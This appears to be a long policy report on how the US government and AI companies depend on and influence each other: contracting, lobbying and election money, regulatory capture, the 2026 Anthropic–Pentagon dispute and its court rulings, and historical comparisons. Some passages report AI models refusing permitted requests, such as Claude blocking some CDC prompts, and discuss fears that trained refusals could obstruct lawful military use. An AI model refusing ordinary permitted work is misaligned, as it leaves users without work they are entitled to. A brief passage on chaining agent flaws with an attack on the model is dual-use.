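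In Johansen and Kruck's theory, a government's choice depends on two pressures. Fast technological change makes the government need the companies more, and strong rivalry with other states makes it want more control. Johansen and Kruck match each of the four combinations of these pressures to a period of US policy on autonomous weapons.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | State and companies build capacity together (1990s) | State builds its own capacity (mid to late 2010s) |
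| Fast technological change | Soft, mostly voluntary rules (2000s to mid-2010s) | Binding rules with monitoring and penalties (early 2020s) |

The study traced the policy through official documents, budgets and weapons programmes, and found that each approach disappointed officials and led to the next. In the 2000s the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a large programme of networked vehicles. Pentagon leaders struggled to oversee the programme, and the Army eventually cancelled it. When the Pentagon later tried to build its own AI capacity, it couldn't compete with companies for staff. The shifts did not follow changes of party, as the state-led approach began in Barack Obama's second term and peaked in Donald Trump's first.

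The theory fits the history a little too neatly. Johansen and Kruck judge the pressures partly from patent counts and the tone of policy documents, which leave room for interpretation. They class the mid to late 2010s as a slower period for AI, although Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They also study only one country and one kind of weapon, though they expect similar patterns in other advanced democracies.

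Recent events only partly fit the theory. Both pressures have been strong since 2025, so the theory predicts binding rules. The US government has used binding orders against particular companies, but its general approach to frontier developers relies on a voluntary accord. The theory's prediction that no approach will last fits better.

For his doctoral thesis in law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms of various sizes about the Pentagon as a customer, then interviewed some of them about their reasons. The respondents found the Pentagon attractive despite its contract rules, which he considers among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They wanted contracts that both sides could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the product developed, whereas traditional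 defence contracts fix the requirements in advance.

Bowne's findings suggest that slow contracting did more than politics to keep AI firms away from the Pentagon. But he finished the study in February 2023, when frontier developers had little revenue, and people willing to answer a survey about the Pentagon may like it more than most. The findings don't show how much control a company would accept today in return for 0.2% of its revenue.

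He mainly recommends making more use of "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon used these agreements for its 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic. Poulson points out that they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website, and thinks this helps explain why almost nobody noticed OpenAI's Cyber Command contract. Agreements that narrow the adoption gap can therefore make it harder for outsiders to check what the military has bought.

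### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic registered to lobby the US government for the first time in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent a record $2.11 million, about 42 times that minimum. Nvidia and OpenAI also set records, spending $2.15 million and $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in that title comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Older technology companies still spend more, with Google regularly exceeding $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

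AI companies lobby governments for help as well as against regulation. For instance, OpenAI sought antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. A narrow exemption would let developers warn each other about a dangerous flaw without fear of prosecution, while a broad one could let them coordinate prices or release dates.

Election spending is much larger, and most of it passes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they stay independent of candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, wants a single national framework that regulates AI lightly. Nearly all its money came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the two investors' firm, which holds a stake in OpenAI. Public First Action wants more government oversight, and Anthropic supplied half of its $80 million,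 according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of these groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

| Flow of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon award to Anthropic, ceiling | $200 million | Two years |
| Pentagon commitments under OpenAI's similar award | About $2 million | By early 2026 |
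| Nvidia's federal lobbying | $6.0 million | January–September 2026 |
| Anthropic's federal lobbying | $5.6 million | January–September 2026 |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying | $3.8 million | January–September 2026 |
| Donations to Leading the Future | $125.8 million | Election cycle to 29 October 2026 |
| Donations to Public First Action | $80 million | By September 2026 |

Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action equals about seven and a half hours of revenue at its May run rate, so sums that overwhelm a congressional candidate are trivial for the company.

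By late June, groups that favour stronger AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was therefore wrong to tell reporters that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Both sides draw heavily on people and companies with a direct financial interest in AI.

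It's hard to tell how much this spending affected the elections. The Intercept's analysis of federal records found that the two main networks put $50.7 million into party primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, as reported in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law, and he lost. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million in support from two AI-linked committees, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. WIRED found that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, but that most of its money went to candidates who were likely to win anyway, as reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

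Election wins and losses are therefore a poor measure of what political spending achieves. Money for a safe candidate can't change the result, but it may buy a hearing afterwards. Leading the Future backed Representative Jay Obernolte as one of its "proven legislative champions" on AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Such donations may reward views that a legislator already held. Attacks may also influence lawmakers who weren't targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, argues that the network meant to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety. If she is right, the main effect would be bills that were never introduced, which can't be counted.

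### How dependence widens the gap

A government that relies on companies for expertise may find it hard to check what it has bought. According to CNN's sources, as reported by The Daily Beast, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026 because an intelligence report wrongly claimed that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The sources said that an analyst had used a chatbot to examine the ship's cargo and AI again to write the report, and that the military had no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce. The Pentagon declined to comment on specific reports but said it rigorously verifies intelligence. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

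Regulators can force companies to answer questions, which makes them less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy. The agency still needs staff who can interpret the answers.

Buying and promoting AI can also make a government a weaker regulator of it. Suppose a regulator finds a flaw that justifies suspending a model for two months. If only private firms use the model, the regulator has to weigh their losses against the danger. If the tax office and the army also use it, other parts of the government will ask the regulator to wait. The Ohio venture has the same problem, because one federal department is a partner in it and other federal agencies may have to regulate its power plant and models.

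#### Conflicts of interest

People who move between government and AI companies bring knowledge that officials badly need, but they also bring contacts and loyalties. Paul Nakasone led Cyber Command and the National Security Agency before he joined OpenAI's board, and OpenAI then won its Cyber Command contract. Poulson asked what the company had done to manage a real or perceived conflict of interest and got no reply. He reports no evidence that Nakasone influenced the award.

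POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* documents more direct involvement at a smaller supplier, Rhombus Power, which claimed that its software had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Retired generals and former officials introduced the company to military leaders. In one email, its chief executive asked Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who advised the company, to speak to the commander of US special operations forces about funding. Military officials repeatedly warned Rhombus staff to stop going around official contracting channels. Former employees and officials told POGO that the product often fell short of the company's claims. A former Rhombus vice president is suing the company over its handling of classified information, among other things. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence to support the allegations.

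Family investments can raise similar questions. Reflection AI, one of seven companies that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May 2026, is backed by 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World. The report doesn't suggest that this backing affected the Pentagon's choice. But Reflection was much less well known than the other six, and outsiders can't rule out favouritism unless the Pentagon explains how it chose.

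In each of these cases, officials may pick a worse product, or learn of its faults later, because somebody they trust has vouched for it. Time pressure makes this more likely, because an official who has a month to choose a supplier will lean more on personal recommendations than one who has time to run a trial.

#### Vendor lock-in

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier that is costly or slow to end. During a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using the company's tools within six months. Staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to stop because they considered the alternatives inferior. The Pentagon's chief technology officer called Anthropic's Mythos model a "separate national security moment" but insisted that the company was still a risk. A threat to drop a supplier is less effective when the supplier knows how much officials want its next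 product.

Lock-in comes as much from what people build around a model as from the model itself. If changing models meant retesting each of the 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil for one hour, the work would take about 55 people a full year. Many of those agents are probably trivial or abandoned, but someone would have to identify them.

The Pentagon said that its seven agreements would prevent "vendor lock". They should help, but the seven companies are not interchangeable. Nvidia mainly makes chips, while Microsoft and Amazon provide the cloud computing that other companies' models often run on. An office that replaces one model with another on the same cloud still depends on the cloud provider. To protect itself, the Pentagon also needs to keep its data and test results in a form it can take elsewhere, and to practise switching before it has to.

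### How dependence can narrow the gap

Close ties also give governments knowledge they could not get as outsiders. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI's engineers had not seen how these could be combined with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, faster than any regulator could have written and enforced a rule. But the arrangement was voluntary, so it worked only because the company wanted the help.

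Ties to industry also speed up delivery. Private investors and civilian customers have already paid to develop the models, so a defence ministry can buy one without waiting two years for new budget money. A contract can also set conditions sooner than a statute. Johansen and Kruck count contract terms as a form of state control, because the government can stop paying if a supplier breaks them. A ministry could require incident reports within 48 hours, access for its own testers and notice of every model update without a vote in parliament. How many of these terms it gets depends on how much the supplier wants the contract. Several agencies that demanded the same terms together would have more bargaining power than each would alone.

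### Companies that ask for regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to favor the interests of the industry they cover. Lobbying doesn't prove capture, because companies sometimes know best which rule would work, and advocates of strict rules lobby too. Capture is harder to judge in AI because developers have often asked governments to regulate them. One test is how much a proposed rule would burden the company that supports it, and how it would affect competitors and existing rules.

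In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license developers of the most capable models. The US had no bill ready at the time. Licensing could have protected OpenAI by making it harder for newcomers to compete, although Altman said the rules should spare small companies. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately tried to soften the EU's AI Act, which was closer to becoming law. In 2022 the company had urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. The final Act gave such models a separate set of duties.

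In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed a California bill that would require large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did. It therefore expected compliance to cost little, and the law would stop competitors from saving money by doing less. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't shut out small firms. Because the law suited Anthropic and probably served the public too, the endorsement is equally weak evidence of regulatory capture and of Anthropic's willingness to support a rule that hurt it.

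Companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic has called for tight controls on exports of AI chips to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has fought them. The US government imposed such controls despite Nvidia's opposition, and Johansen and Kruck cite them as evidence that the government doesn't simply serve domestic industry. The controls cost Nvidia more than they cost Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors need the chips.

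The best test so far is the dispute over who should regulate AI. OpenAI wants only federal rules, while Anthropic also supports state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, opposes state rules and wants Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*. Asking for federal regulation can therefore mean asking for less regulation. For example, if a state requires developers to report a serious incident within three days, a federal law that overrides that rule and allows 30 days would be binding and nationwide but weaker.

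Companies have a fair complaint, since 50 different sets of state rules would burden small developers most. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim proposed a narrow bargain in October 2025, in which Congress would require transparency, and perhaps testing, from frontier developers and would override state laws only on those subjects. He rejected a broader deal in which safety advocates would accept much wider limits on state law in exchange for federal frontier rules.

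The AI industry had not won either version of its national framework from Congress by the November 2026 elections, despite two years of record spending, which suggests that it hadn't fully captured Congress. New York and California had also passed laws that much of the industry opposed. The industry did better with President Trump, who threatened to sue states over their AI laws and settled for a voluntary accord with the companies. He may have wanted light rules whatever the companies spent, so his actions don't prove that they captured him. But one president is easier to persuade than a majority of the House and 60 senators, and an executive order can weaken oversight within days.

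## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

Suppliers can limit what a government does with AI by writing conditions into the contract. Anthropic placed two such limits on military use of its model, Claude, and in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to force the company to drop them. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made public many of the two sides' private emails and memos.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

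When US defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's version of the usage policy came to permit foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That version always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, letting the model kill without a person deciding on the attack).

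These two limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what military users typed, and it had no technical means of stopping them from breaking the rules. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and those refusals take effect whether or not the customer agrees to them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked with its partners to adapt the system. Much of the legal argument was about whether Anthropic's insistence on contractual limits gave the Pentagon reason to fear trained refusals.

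### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises one of the company's court filings, dates the demand to September. The "any lawful use" term therefore started as the Pentagon's position in a contract negotiation, about four months before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required it in every Pentagon contract for AI.

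Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree. The California court describes these private talks as respectful, but the two sides were sharper in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

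Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to direct private companies to serve national defence.

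The first threat implied that Anthropic was dangerous, and the second that it was essential. A supplier can be both, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a customer that can't do without it. But carrying out the second threat would have left the military using a model that Hegseth was ready to call a security risk.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade anyone who does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud company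 with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic.

Michael then finished a four-page memo on the risk on Monday 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

### The argument for the Pentagon

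Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His accusation reflects a serious argument about democracy, that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than the unelected board of an AI company. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military's powers would depend on which companies it bought from.

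The Pentagon also argued that a supplier's limits could fail troops during an operation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a battle. The government later abandoned this claim because Anthropic cannot reach a model once it has delivered it. The argument is stronger when applied to the next model. In an April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates and that Claude contains safeguards against uses the company considers harmful. If Anthropic objected to something the military did, it could train the next version to refuse. The Pentagon tests each new model before use, but testers can miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation.

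Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Michael says that at a meeting in December, Anthropic told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In a conversation with another contractor, an Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from a conservative outlet, says that press reports in the court record identify this operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government named no step the company took to stop it. The incident is very weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, but somewhat better evidence that commanders might have to discuss a contract with a supplier at a bad moment.

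Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to ban Claude from every federal agency, since most agencies don't fight wars.

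### The argument for Anthropic

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. A manufacturer often knows such things better than its customer. An engine maker, for example, may forbid use above a certain temperature without claiming authority over where the aircraft flies.

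The Pentagon could answer that it has its own testers, and that its directive on autonomous weapons already requires senior officials to review most of them. On this view, Anthropic could give its opinion of Claude's reliability, but the Pentagon was entitled to make the final decision. Anthropic's position looks stronger if the review is weak, and the Pentagon had severely cut its central testing office in 2025. Because the directive is its own policy, the Pentagon can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

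Anthropic's objection on surveillance concerned gaps in the law. Amodei wrote that AI makes new forms of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency can lawfully buy location and purchase records for a million Americans, and an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling everyone would take two million hours, or about 1,000 analysts working for a year. No agency would do that without a very good reason, so the labour required protects people even where the law doesn't. A model that writes each profile in seconds removes that protection without any change in the law. A promise to use AI only lawfully then offers little protection, because the legal limits depend on surveillance being slow and expensive.

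This is a clear example of a rule gap, but that doesn't mean a company should fill it. Americans who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike another supplier's, and they can't vote out either company. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its reasons were not purely technical, and those values could lead to more limits. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

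### The California ruling

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the bans on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in the posts announcing the ban, and Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was part of the risk. The limits had already been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern.

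She also ruled that the law the Pentagon had used, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, did not apply to Anthropic. Congress passed it in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, and a company that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly.

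The procedure was faulty as well. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered, but the Pentagon mentioned none in its letters. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

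### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under this statute while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion.

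Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something malicious, like the other items on the list. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so intentions don't matter. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState quotes Katsas as accepting that the company does this "with noble intentions". Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) adds that he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear future changes to Claude's design that would block uses it considered authorised.

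This has a practical logic, because a soldier whose software refuses an urgent and lawful request is equally stuck whether a spy or a conscientious engineer caused the refusal. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to all of them. A summary for government contractors on Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can now qualify as manipulation if they might disrupt a government function. The Pentagon would still have to find that a particular supplier poses a national security risk, but it would have wide discretion in choosing that supplier.

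| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | A harmless error |
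| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contracts upheld |

The majority held that the two rulings can coexist because the statutes differ. That difference explains why the courts disagreed about hostile intent, but not why they disagreed about retaliation, where they considered largely the same events. The timing of the ban doesn't show whether it was retaliation, because Amodei had rejected the contract term and criticised it in the same public statement the day before.

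The breadth of each measure is more informative. Lin also considered a government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor. These went far beyond what a worried customer would need, which suggests punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks more like an ordinary decision about suppliers. Both courts could be partly right if officials had a real concern about Claude and also wanted to make an example of the company. But the courts would still conflict over the designation itself, because Hegseth made both versions at the same time and from the same evidence.

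### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had already described the designation as overreach at the hearing in May, according to Courthouse News. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the hearing that the only remaining worry was about limits hidden in future models, and that the Pentagon could deal with it by not buying those models. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had used the designation because it needed to act quickly. The six-month phase-out fits poorly with that claim, although a military that depends on a product may find the risk urgent and still need months to stop using the product.

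On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company cites Henderson's dissent and argues that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor. It warns that this gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

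By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

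### What happened to Claude and Anthropic

In early March the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Claude within 180 days, which meant by the start of September. By the time of the D.C. Circuit ruling, the deadline was 30 September, according to Mondaq. The Pentagon can now exclude Claude from its own systems, including classified ones, and from work that contractors do for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and so can military contractors in business unrelated to their Pentagon work.

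Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers asked about the consequences, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Yet Anthropic's revenue run rate more than doubled between March and May. Lin gave such growth figures little weight because her March order had suspended most of the bans. The refusal may also have attracted customers. The D.C. Circuit quoted a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that their app had risen to second place in the app store.

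Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on its Mythos model on 17 April, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

### The agreements with other companies

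OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use AI on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI, and the Pentagon soon added Oracle. These agreements allow lawful operational use, which Anthropic had refused.

Some of the companies say they kept limits anyway. Sam Altman of OpenAI said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, the two issues on which Anthropic had refused to compromise. Google's contract reportedly states that its models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

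How much these limits restrict the Pentagon depends on their wording. A clause that forbids autonomous attacks only where Pentagon policy requires human control adds almost nothing to that policy, and it weakens if the Pentagon relaxes the policy. Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same even if the law changed. OpenAI said it would keep a safety layer around its models, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo. He was attacking a competitor and may have been unfair. If OpenAI does run such a layer, it has more technical control over how the military uses its models than Anthropic ever had over Claude. The Pentagon would then have allowed OpenAI a practical version of the power it feared Anthropic having.

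Nobody outside can check this properly, because the full contracts are not public.

### Contracts in place of laws

Congress had not decided whether the military may use AI to profile Americans in bulk from data it can lawfully obtain, or how reliable a general-purpose model must be before it can be used in killing. Instead, a few officials and executives settled these questions for the time being in a contract negotiation. The next contract can change the answers without public debate. The public learned the details of this negotiation only because the talks failed and Anthropic sued.

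Neither side could get what it wanted from the other. The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's terms, but it needed at least six months to replace Claude, even though Hegseth had said there were many other vendors. The contract gave the Pentagon little financial influence over Anthropic, so it made legal threats. Anthropic kept its limits on Claude but couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying a similar model with weaker limits. A single company's refusal can therefore delay a military use of AI for about as long as it takes to switch suppliers. The delay would last longer only if the other leading developers insisted on the same terms.

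The dispute also shows how slowly courts move compared with AI. Fourteen months after the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses", the courts had still not resolved the case, even though the D.C. Circuit had expedited it. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about elevenfold in that time. Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare was about the models of 2025 and early 2026, so it may be out of date before the litigation ends. But the company's point about surveillance law becomes more pressing as the models improve.

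This dispute cannot establish how states and AI companies generally behave, because it involved one country, a company with unusually strong public views on safety and an administration unusually hostile to that company. A different defence secretary might have quietly changed supplier. The rulings do not show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, or how Claude would have performed if used for them.

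The case also can't show whether the ban frightened other suppliers into accepting weaker limits, which may be the ban's most important effect. Industry groups told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the ban would discourage open discussion of risks, but both groups were supporting Anthropic. A better test would compare the limits suppliers asked for before and after February 2026, but that would require access to the contracts and their drafts.

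## Are AI's risks harder to manage than those of earlier technologies?

Private organisations have helped to build dangerous technologies for a long time. In 1942 the US Army hired the chemical company DuPont, for a fee of one dollar, to build and run reactors that would make plutonium for an atomic bomb. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. But the government owned DuPont's plant, the plutonium and the patents, so DuPont couldn't attach conditions to the plutonium's use the way Anthropic did with Claude.

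People who think AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons usually give some mix of four reasons: AI changes faster, private companies own it, the same work produces its commercial and military benefits, and rival governments treat a company's progress as its country's.

### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and encryption

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Internet and civilian encryption | Frontier AI |
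|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Governments, with contractors running many sites | Chemical companies and army scientists | Universities and contractors, later companies and hobbyists | Private companies |
| Who paid | Governments | Governments, drawing on an existing civilian industry | The US military at first, then mostly companies | Mostly investors and customers |
| How easily others can copy it | Very hard without plutonium or enriched uranium | Fairly hard, as it takes chemists and dangerous materials | Trivial once the software is public | Hard to train, but trivial once the developer publishes the model |
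| What inspectors can see | Plants, missiles and test explosions | Factories, though many also make civilian products | Very little | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| First use to a major binding international rule | 18 years (1945 to the 1963 test ban) | A rule existed 16 years before the first large attack in 1915; a full ban took effect 82 years after it | 35 years (1969 to a cybercrime treaty in 2004) | 20 months (ChatGPT to the EU's AI Act) |

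These dates give little support to the idea that AI rules are unusually late. The comparison makes AI regulation look stronger than it is, though, because the AI Act exempts military uses and covers only the EU market, and no worldwide treaty limits frontier models. Governments have usually acted faster on their own than together. The US Congress made nuclear materials a state monopoly in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, and China regulated chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

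International rules on nuclear weapons came after some of the worst danger had passed. Governments agreed to a test ban the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, when at least five countries had nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether good management or luck did more to prevent a nuclear war, so this history is poor evidence that late rules are safe. The rules can also lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

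Gas warfare shows how an army can get around an early rule. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in 1915, the German army released chlorine from cylinders on the ground, which allowed it to claim that the ban did not apply.

Encryption is the closest precedent for the problem of copying. American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon that needed an export licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of its export limits. The licensing rule existed before PGP did, but it failed because anyone could copy the software.

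AI developers can publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which lets anyone with suitable computers run it. At least seven Chinese developers now publish the weights of highly capable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. A government can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But losing control of a technology isn't always a disaster. Officials warned that encryption would protect criminals, and it did, but it also made online banking and shopping possible.

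AI probably compares worst with earlier technologies on inspection. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the United States and the Soviet Union banned one missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no similar measurement can show whether an AI model will do something harmful. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but experts don't yet agree on how to interpret the results.

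### Speed of change

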